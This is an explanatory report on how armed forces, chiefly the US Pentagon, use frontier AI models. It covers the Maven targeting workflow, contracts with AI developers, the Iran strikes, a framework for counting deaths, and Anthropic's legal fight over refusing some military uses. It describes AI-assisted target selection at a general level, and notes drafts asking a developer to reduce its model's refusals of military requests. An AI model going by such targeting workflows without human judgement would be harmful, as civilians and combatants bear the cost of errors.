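# Military use of frontier AI models, and whether AGI would be used to reduce or increase deaths

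## What is being asked, and how could it be answered?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find targets, plan operations and guide weapons. Older military AI was mostly narrow. A program built to spot vehicles in aerial footage, for example, could do nothing else. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the same model can summarise intercepted messages, write software and draft a plan of attack. The best-known examples are the models behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Their developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, have all supplied models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

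The same developers say that advanced AI will save a great many lives, largely through medicine and science. Critics see a contradiction between this claim and the military contracts, which some take as a preview of what more powerful systems will do. Part of that dispute is moral, but much of it depends on how many more or fewer people die because armed forces have this technology, a factual question that people seldom spell out.

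The more powerful systems are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Other definitions differ. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever operations would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a standard that 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, finds closely fits the company's products. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

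In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AI became general as soon as it mastered language, and Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, who thinks Astra is fast but lacks a creative spark. If AGI must be able to do nearly all intellectual work, Astra probably fell short. That standard matters for the military question because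 it includes the work of intelligence analysts, targeting officers and military lawyers.

### Software that advises and weapons that attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or proposes actions while a person makes the formal decision. US forces used one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

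Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by where each is used in the targeting process. Commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and someone assesses the result. Autonomous weapons operate only while the unit is carrying out the mission. People have already made the decision in general terms (this type of target, in this area, for this long), and the weapon determines the specifics. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Decision support can be used at every step, although its use in setting high-level goals is still mostly aspirational. Language models are mostly used for decision support. For example, one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps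 choose the munition for destroying a given target.

The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas if decision-support software makes the same mistake, nobody dies until a person accepts the output and acts on it. How much protection this human step gives depends on the person. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can reduce the human to a passive approver.

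The same system can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Similarly, a model that writes target lists remains an adviser in substance only as long as somebody has the time and information to reject an entry.

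Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), called the text "significantly watered down". A conference in November then failed to produce a mandate for a treaty. JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Even a strict treaty could leave most current military uses of frontier models unaffected, because those uses are decision support.

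### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, and it applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Separate rules govern whether a state may go to war at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with international humanitarian law. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on the fighting in the Middle East set out three duties that bind every side in every armed conflict.

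Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A bomber crew may target an ammunition depot, but not the flats where the depot's cleaners live.

Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must not strike even a military target if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander may not destroy a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof.

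Precautions are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the means and timing that do the least harm, giving warning where they can, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a planner should not hit a depot beside a market at noon if the depot will still be full at midnight, when fewer civilians are nearby. The duty covers only feasible precautions. Queguiner treats Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, as its primary source.

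None of this requires an army to minimise deaths. The law lets a party attack any number of enemy combatants, unless they are wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of the fight, and it permits some civilian deaths as a side effect. A strike can be lawful and kill dozens of people, or unlawful and kill nobody, as when a missile is aimed at a clinic that happens to be empty. So evidence that AI helps an army obey the law would be good news, but it would not show whether fewer people die. The ICRC adds that the legal judgement always stays with people. A commander may use a software estimate of how many civilians a blast would kill, but the estimate does not determine whether the attack is lawful.

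### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about AI companies and armed forces involve three questions: whether military AI raises or lowers the number of deaths, whether one company's participation changes that number, and whether current military work predicts what AGI would be used for. People often answer one of these and believe they have answered all three.

Each question about deaths needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action in question. For military AI as a whole, the counterfactual is armed forces fighting the same conflicts with older tools. For a single company, it is armed forces buying from another supplier or using a weaker model. The two answers can differ. If military AI increases deaths overall, one company's contract still reduces them if the model that would replace its product makes more mistakes. If military AI reduces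 deaths but three rivals already supply it, a fourth supplier is responsible for little of the reduction.

Whether AGI would be used to reduce or increase deaths is a question about the future, and today's death toll does not settle it. An armed force might use a model mainly for paperwork now and for targeting in five years. A developer might earn little of its income from the military now and most of it later, or the reverse. The forecast depends on who will control the systems, what those people want and what can restrain them.

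### The accounting

Take some fixed period, say ten years. The net effect of AI on deaths is the number of people expected to die with it minus the number expected to die without it. Call that difference Δ. A positive Δ means that AI costs lives. Three channels feed into it:

Δ = (N₁d₁ − N₀d₀) + (p₁W₁ − p₀W₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

The subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it. N is the number of attacks by all sides in conflicts smaller than a large war, and d is the average number of deaths per attack. The probability of a large war is p, and W is the number of people such a war would kill. Attacks within a large war count toward W and not N, so that no death is counted twice. S is the number of deaths that civilian uses of AI prevent.

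AI can make each attack less deadly and still increase total deaths if it also leads to more attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI an army makes 100 attacks that kill five people each, for a total of 500 deaths. With AI, each attack kills only three people, but planning is so much faster that the army makes 200 attacks and kills 600 people. A report that AI made attacks 40% less deadly would be accurate, even though total deaths rose by 20%. At three deaths per attack, total deaths fall only if the number of attacks grows by less than two thirds.

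The ICRC wrote in a submission to the United Nations that well-designed decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, which concerns d. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warn that the technology could accelerate the pace and scale of warfare, which largely concerns N. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be right, and total deaths then depend on the product of N and d. Extra attacks may also prevent other deaths, for instance by destroying rocket launchers before their crews fire or by ending a conflict sooner, so N has to include the enemy's attacks as well.

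The figure for d should include indirect deaths as well as those from the blast. The ICRC notes that attacks on a power station can cut off water, sanitation and hospitals far beyond the point of impact, and planners must weigh such harm when it is foreseeable. If d counted only blast deaths, a technology that shifted deaths from the explosion to the weeks after it would look less deadly than it is.

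Expected deaths from a large war are its probability multiplied by its death toll, so a small change in the probability can have a large effect. If a war that would kill ten million people has a 1% chance of happening in the period, expected deaths are 100,000. If AI raises the chance to 1.1%, expected deaths go up by 10,000, a hundred times the increase in the example about attacks. If AI also shortened the war, so that it killed eight million, expected deaths would drop to 88,000. AI's effect on large wars may therefore matter most, but nobody can measure the probabilities or death tolls needed to calculate it.

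Deaths prevented by civilian uses are subtracted, and the number to subtract depends on the subject. If the subject is advanced AI as a whole, S₀ is zero and S₁ contains every death prevented by AI-designed drugs and similar uses. If the subject is military AI alone, hospitals and laboratories have AI in both worlds, so S₁ − S₀ is only what the military work adds to civilian benefits or takes away from them, perhaps by paying for research or by tying up engineers and computing power. A developer cannot offset the deaths from a military contract with all the lives its medical tools may save unless the contract makes those tools possible.

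### Whose deaths count

So far the sums have treated every death alike. Consider an invented battle for a town, with and without AI on the attacking side:

| Deaths | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| The attacker's own soldiers | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Enemy soldiers | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 115 | +15 |

Someone who counts only civilians concludes that AI made things worse. The attacker's government, which counts civilians and its own troops, sees deaths fall from 50 to 35. Someone who counts everyone finds that deaths rise. If an enemy soldier's death is given a partial weight w and every other death a weight of 1, the weighted toll changes by 30w − 15. AI then reduces the weighted toll only if an enemy soldier's death counts for less than half as much as anyone else's.

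The law of war does not settle how much each death should count. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it allows attacks on enemy combatants. But a combatant's death can be lawful and still matter, and many soldiers are conscripts. Governments owe a special duty to the troops they send into danger, and a commander will naturally put those troops first. Others would give less weight to the deaths of an aggressor's soldiers, which requires agreement on who the aggressor is.

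When military uses of AI are compared with medical ones, the strongest case is for counting everyone. Developers who promise that AI will save lives do not sort patients by nationality or occupation, so counting every cancer patient but leaving out enemy infantry would be a double standard. Because many readers will disagree about how much weight each group should get, it is useful to count the groups separately where the data allow. Often the data do not, because the warring parties dispute which of the dead were civilians.

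### Objections that do not rest on numbers

Some people would oppose certain military uses of AI even if Δ were clearly negative. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said that "we cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines", according to C-UAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. Guterres objects to machines making the decision, so his objection would stand even if the delegate were proved right about harm. Human Rights Watch is also concerned that when a machine picks the target, it may be hard to hold a person accountable for the death.

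These objections apply most strongly to autonomous weapons. They also apply to decision-support systems to the extent that human approval is a formality. An engineer may also refuse to help with killing at all, even knowing that a colleague will do the work instead, believing that people are responsible for their own actions.

The case for military AI also depends on more than the number of deaths. A country that resists an invasion may lose more people than it would by surrendering, and may judge its independence worth the additional deaths. For such a country, an AI system that kept the invader out could be worth having even if it raised the death toll.

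## What do AI companies supply to armed forces, and what is it used for?

Much of what the US military does with frontier models is ordinary office work, but some of it contributes directly to airstrikes. The Pentagon buys models for both uses from the same few companies. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may receive much less. CDAO (2025) described the task as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a job in several steps with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not said which missions the work would serve.

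In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The news site had sued for them under the US Freedom of Information Act.

### What the contract papers contain

The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications include warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. According to The Intercept, the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks were based on these prototypes.

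The Pentagon and the companies exchange information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what they expect later models to do. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation.

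The companies must also give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks that their own next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far have included little evidence and have focused on an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She would rather the public relied on independent assessment. She is right about the incentives, because a supplier gains when its customer fears falling behind. But nobody outside a company knows as much about its unreleased models, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask both the company and independent assessors.

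An amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. It also allows them to go to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region such as the Middle East. The amendment does not establish that any engineer has gone.

The government blacked out much of the papers before releasing them. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, it hid the descriptions of items the Pentagon added to its purchases as the project grew. It also hid an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but those companies' agreements on classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may include one. In two documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often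 its model refused military requests. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The redactions make this hard for outsiders to check.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, concludes from the papers that company engineers are helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also thinks the companies' red lines on autonomous weapons are hard to reconcile with contracts that mention "autonomous systems". The papers do show close collaboration, but the phrase "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence because it could also cover a cargo drone or a program that defends a network. OpenAI told The Intercept, which is suing it over copyright, that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.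 Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

### The move to classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. News outlets have reported six, seven or eight. The first version of the release named seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) gives six because it lists Google separately, as Google's deal had been reported earlier that week.

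The Pentagon describes all eight companies as "frontier" AI companies, but they supply different things. NVIDIA mainly makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing power. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Reflection had not publicly released any model. Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use", and asked for their full text. She also asked whether the department uses AI to select targets at any stage, and how it checks the accuracy of the AI's output.

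The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for cloud systems that hold classified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that frontier models would also spread to the top-secret network and special access programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

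Claude reached classified networks first. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces Claude's arrival to a November 2024 partnership between Palantir and Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, later acknowledged that the department had depended on a single AI vendor. After Anthropic refused to accept all lawful uses, the Pentagon began removing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models.

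In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software in which the models run, as the article implies, so Sankar has a reason to describe the change as painless. If he is right, the Pentagon replaced its main supplier in about seven months.

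### GenAI.mil

Pentagon staff use commercial models for unclassified work through a portal called GenAI.mil. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (CDAO, 2025) announced its launch in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information there.

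The Pentagon's published usage figures are hard to reconcile. The War Department said in May that 1.3 million people had used the portal. In June Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but in September Mazol said that 1.7 million had ever used the portal and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. That same week, a top official said the portal had had more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so either use jumped within days or the officials were counting different things.

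Mazol's figure of half a million is probably the best guide to regular use, because it counts people who rely on the tools rather than everyone who has tried them. Most early use also seems to have been light. The Pentagon counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, and even 90 million would be about 70 per user, or roughly one every two days.

### From paperwork to target lists

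Staff use the portal mostly for documents. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that employees can set up ChatGPT for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. Someone also familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting (*Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, 2026). In October the Pentagon began a pilot in which AI helps manage the classification of documents (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

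There is good evidence that these uses exist, because the Pentagon itself announces them. Officials say the tools cut many tasks from months to days but give no measurements, so the evidence that they help much is poor. Using the tools for office work can also indirectly support fighting. Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, said the time saved lets staff "focus on the mission", which for some of them is combat.

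Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said in September that the Maven Smart System was taking on supply chains, force readiness and budgets. Much of this was still in progress. The war in Iran had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock, and Stanley has said that he wants to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. If the work succeeds, it could reduce or increase deaths, since an army that knows its stocks can keep its own troops supplied but can also keep bombing for longer.

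The same software can help with rescue. In November 2025 the Alaska Army National Guard used Maven in a disaster-response exercise to combine road maps with earthquake data and match requests for help to the units that could meet them. A language model may have contributed little to this work.

All four of the 2025 contracts name cybersecurity as an area in which the companies will refine their models, but the contract papers give little other detail about cyber defence. OpenAI told The Intercept that its tools support "vital cyber defense efforts". These statements are evidence of what the parties intend, but a documented attack that the tools had stopped would be stronger evidence.

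The use of AI for intelligence analysis is better documented, because officials describe it on the record and in some detail. Stanley said at a conference covered by Defense One that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Computer-vision models do most of the marking. They are trained to recognise objects in pictures and are much narrower than Claude or ChatGPT. Language models are used afterwards. Sean Batir, who was chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, has said that they can take in thousands of these detections and find patterns in them over time.

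In early 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and press reports said that they used Claude in the operation. This much-discussed case may belong under operational planning. CSIS repeats the reports and adds only that Claude ran inside a Palantir system, which it does not name. Claude may have summarised intercepted messages, compared routes or done something more routine. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether it made the raid more or less deadly.

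Proposing targets is the closest that language models are reported to come to killing, and the main example is the Iran war. Autonomous weapons go further. The New York Times reported in August 2026 on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on NVIDIA chips, as The Intercept noted. NVIDIA therefore supplied a component, which is a different role from providing the model that picks a target.

### How the Maven Smart System works

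Project Maven began in 2017 to help analyse drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan, because there was far more of it than analysts could watch. Satellites produce even more imagery. In 2022 an executive at the imaging company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir took over. "Maven" now covers several programmes, including the Maven Smart System, which is the one commanders and their staff see on screen.

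Suppose that an enemy has parked a mobile missile launcher near a wood. The accounts by CSIS and by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, suggest roughly the following sequence:

1. The system gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and puts them on one map. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
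2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. Analysts confirm or correct the label.
3. The launcher joins a list of possible targets. Staff can ask for lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank the entries by strategic importance.
4. A recommendation algorithm looks for aircraft or other units that could hit the launcher. It ranks them by considerations such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and the system can also propose a direction of attack and a munition.
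5. A commander or another authorised user accepts or rejects the proposal. If the answer is yes, the user can order the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones and other sensors show the result. The system then reviews the damage reports and can produce a new list of targets within minutes.

People therefore intervene mainly when they check the label and when they approve the attack. At the approval stage, someone must judge whether the attack is proportionate. The earlier steps are much faster than they used to be. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that staff once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

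The language model is one of several components in Maven. It runs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects models to military data. Users can ask questions in plain English, have it analyse documents they upload, or build assistants for particular jobs. It also helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Klare says the addition of Claude in late 2024 gave commanders "enhanced targeting options", including the lists and rankings in step 3. CSIS based its own description on unpublished Palantir documents, company demonstrations and interviews in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. One of the demonstrations, from 2023, showed features that Palantir was still planning. There is good evidence that these tools exist, but it is much less clear how often targeting staff rely on them.

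An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, but the only source for it is this anonymous official, whose agency helped to run the programme.

There is better evidence for Maven as a whole. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024, so Claude apparently contributed little or nothing to this gain, and Maven would still be a fast targeting system without frontier models.

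CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its figures cover speed and staffing, but not how often the system marks the wrong object or how often a human catches the mistake. No real civilians are at risk in an exercise, either. A cell of 20 may well be as careful as one of 2,000, but someone would have to measure that separately.

### The scale in Iran

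The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the campaign it is comparing against. CSIS also does not report how many of Maven's proposed targets people rejected, which would be better evidence of human checking than the number struck.

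By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening day's count. Air campaigns often open with targets that planners have prepared in advance, which may partly explain the difference. The White House said the total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which leaves around 8,000 in other categories. It called them all legitimate military targets, but reporters documented destroyed civilian facilities, and one missile hit a girls' school in Minab.

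Stanley called the 13,000 strikes "using AI at scale" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools helped his staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds. Both accounts are first-hand, but they come from people responsible for the software and the campaign. Maven's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the aircraft, missiles and crews, because a longer target list would have made no difference without them.

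Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that US forces were widely using Maven, with Claude integrated, in operations against Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude for "target identification". These reports support the claim that a frontier model was used in targeting, but they do not establish how many of the 13,000 targets were listed by Claude, or how many would have been on the list anyway.

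The war did clearly increase demand for the software. Mazol told a conference held by Harper's publication that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that everybody wanted it once they saw its power. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related system that helps coordinate attacks. In November it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

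### Allies and rivals

Some of this technology has already spread to allies. In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, which includes language models, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting that could be worth up to £750 million over five years. Neither NATO's purchase nor Britain's plan is evidence that their officers have used a frontier model to choose a target.

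According to Defense One, Stanley said the Pentagon was also working with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few other NATO and Asian allies to help them avoid mistakes it had already made. If Maven's language model helps US staff to clear intelligence more quickly for sharing, an ally may attack a target that American software found, even if that ally has bought none itself.

Rival armed forces can benefit too. Albon's outlet, C4ISRNET, reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This was research rather than use by troops in the field, but it means that a company's list of military customers can understate how many armed forces benefit from its models.

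## Can a company control how an armed force uses its model?

A company chooses which model it sells to an armed force and on what terms, but once the model runs on a classified network, the company may be unable to see how it is used. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because both sides had to describe their arrangements in court.

### From two restrictions to a blacklist

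US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These are the company's red lines, which it will not waive at a customer's request. They caused no trouble at first, and the Pentagon even gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

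In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

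Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not agree, and that the threats contradicted each other because one implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential.

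The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that no US company had received before. The day after that, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The war in Iran had begun on 28 February, so US forces used Anthropic's model in the opening weeks of the war while the government was cutting ties with the company.

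### Who should decide?

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's frontier models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets with no human involved. He argues that using them this way would endanger US troops as well as civilians. He thinks partially autonomous weapons are vital to Ukraine's defence, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to America's. He says Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

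The government can buy detailed records about Americans without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thinks this surveillance is legal only because lawmakers have not caught up. He accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

The Pentagon argues that a company should not have authority over military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said the armed forces answer to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a software company. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon's side, makes a milder case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*.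 He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander facing incoming missiles would hardly have time for such a call. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the raid that captured Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and before the blacklisting Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

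Amodei's point about reliability is compatible with Hegseth's about authority. A supplier should not approve missions, but an army would be foolish to ignore a manufacturer's warning that its product will fail at a task. Refusing to sell for one purpose is also not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. But in February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal had more force than an ordinary supplier's. Anthropic's case is weaker on surveillance, because there it is judging what the law ought to be. That is normally for voters and legislators to decide, although they cannot easily restrain a programme that the government keeps secret from them.

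### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms does not meet that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech. In the four-page memo that contained the government's entire rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

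On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the other case 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that he took manipulating a product to require only skilful control, and denying a function to require only declining to allow it.

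Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagree largely because they use different definitions, but they also read the government's motives differently. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. There is evidence for both accounts. Hegseth had already made "any lawful use" a requirement for every supplier in January, which suggests the term itself mattered to him. But although Anthropic's refusal was a reason to end its contract, it does not explain why he tried to cut the company off from every military contractor while denouncing its "arrogance".

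The designation still stands, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

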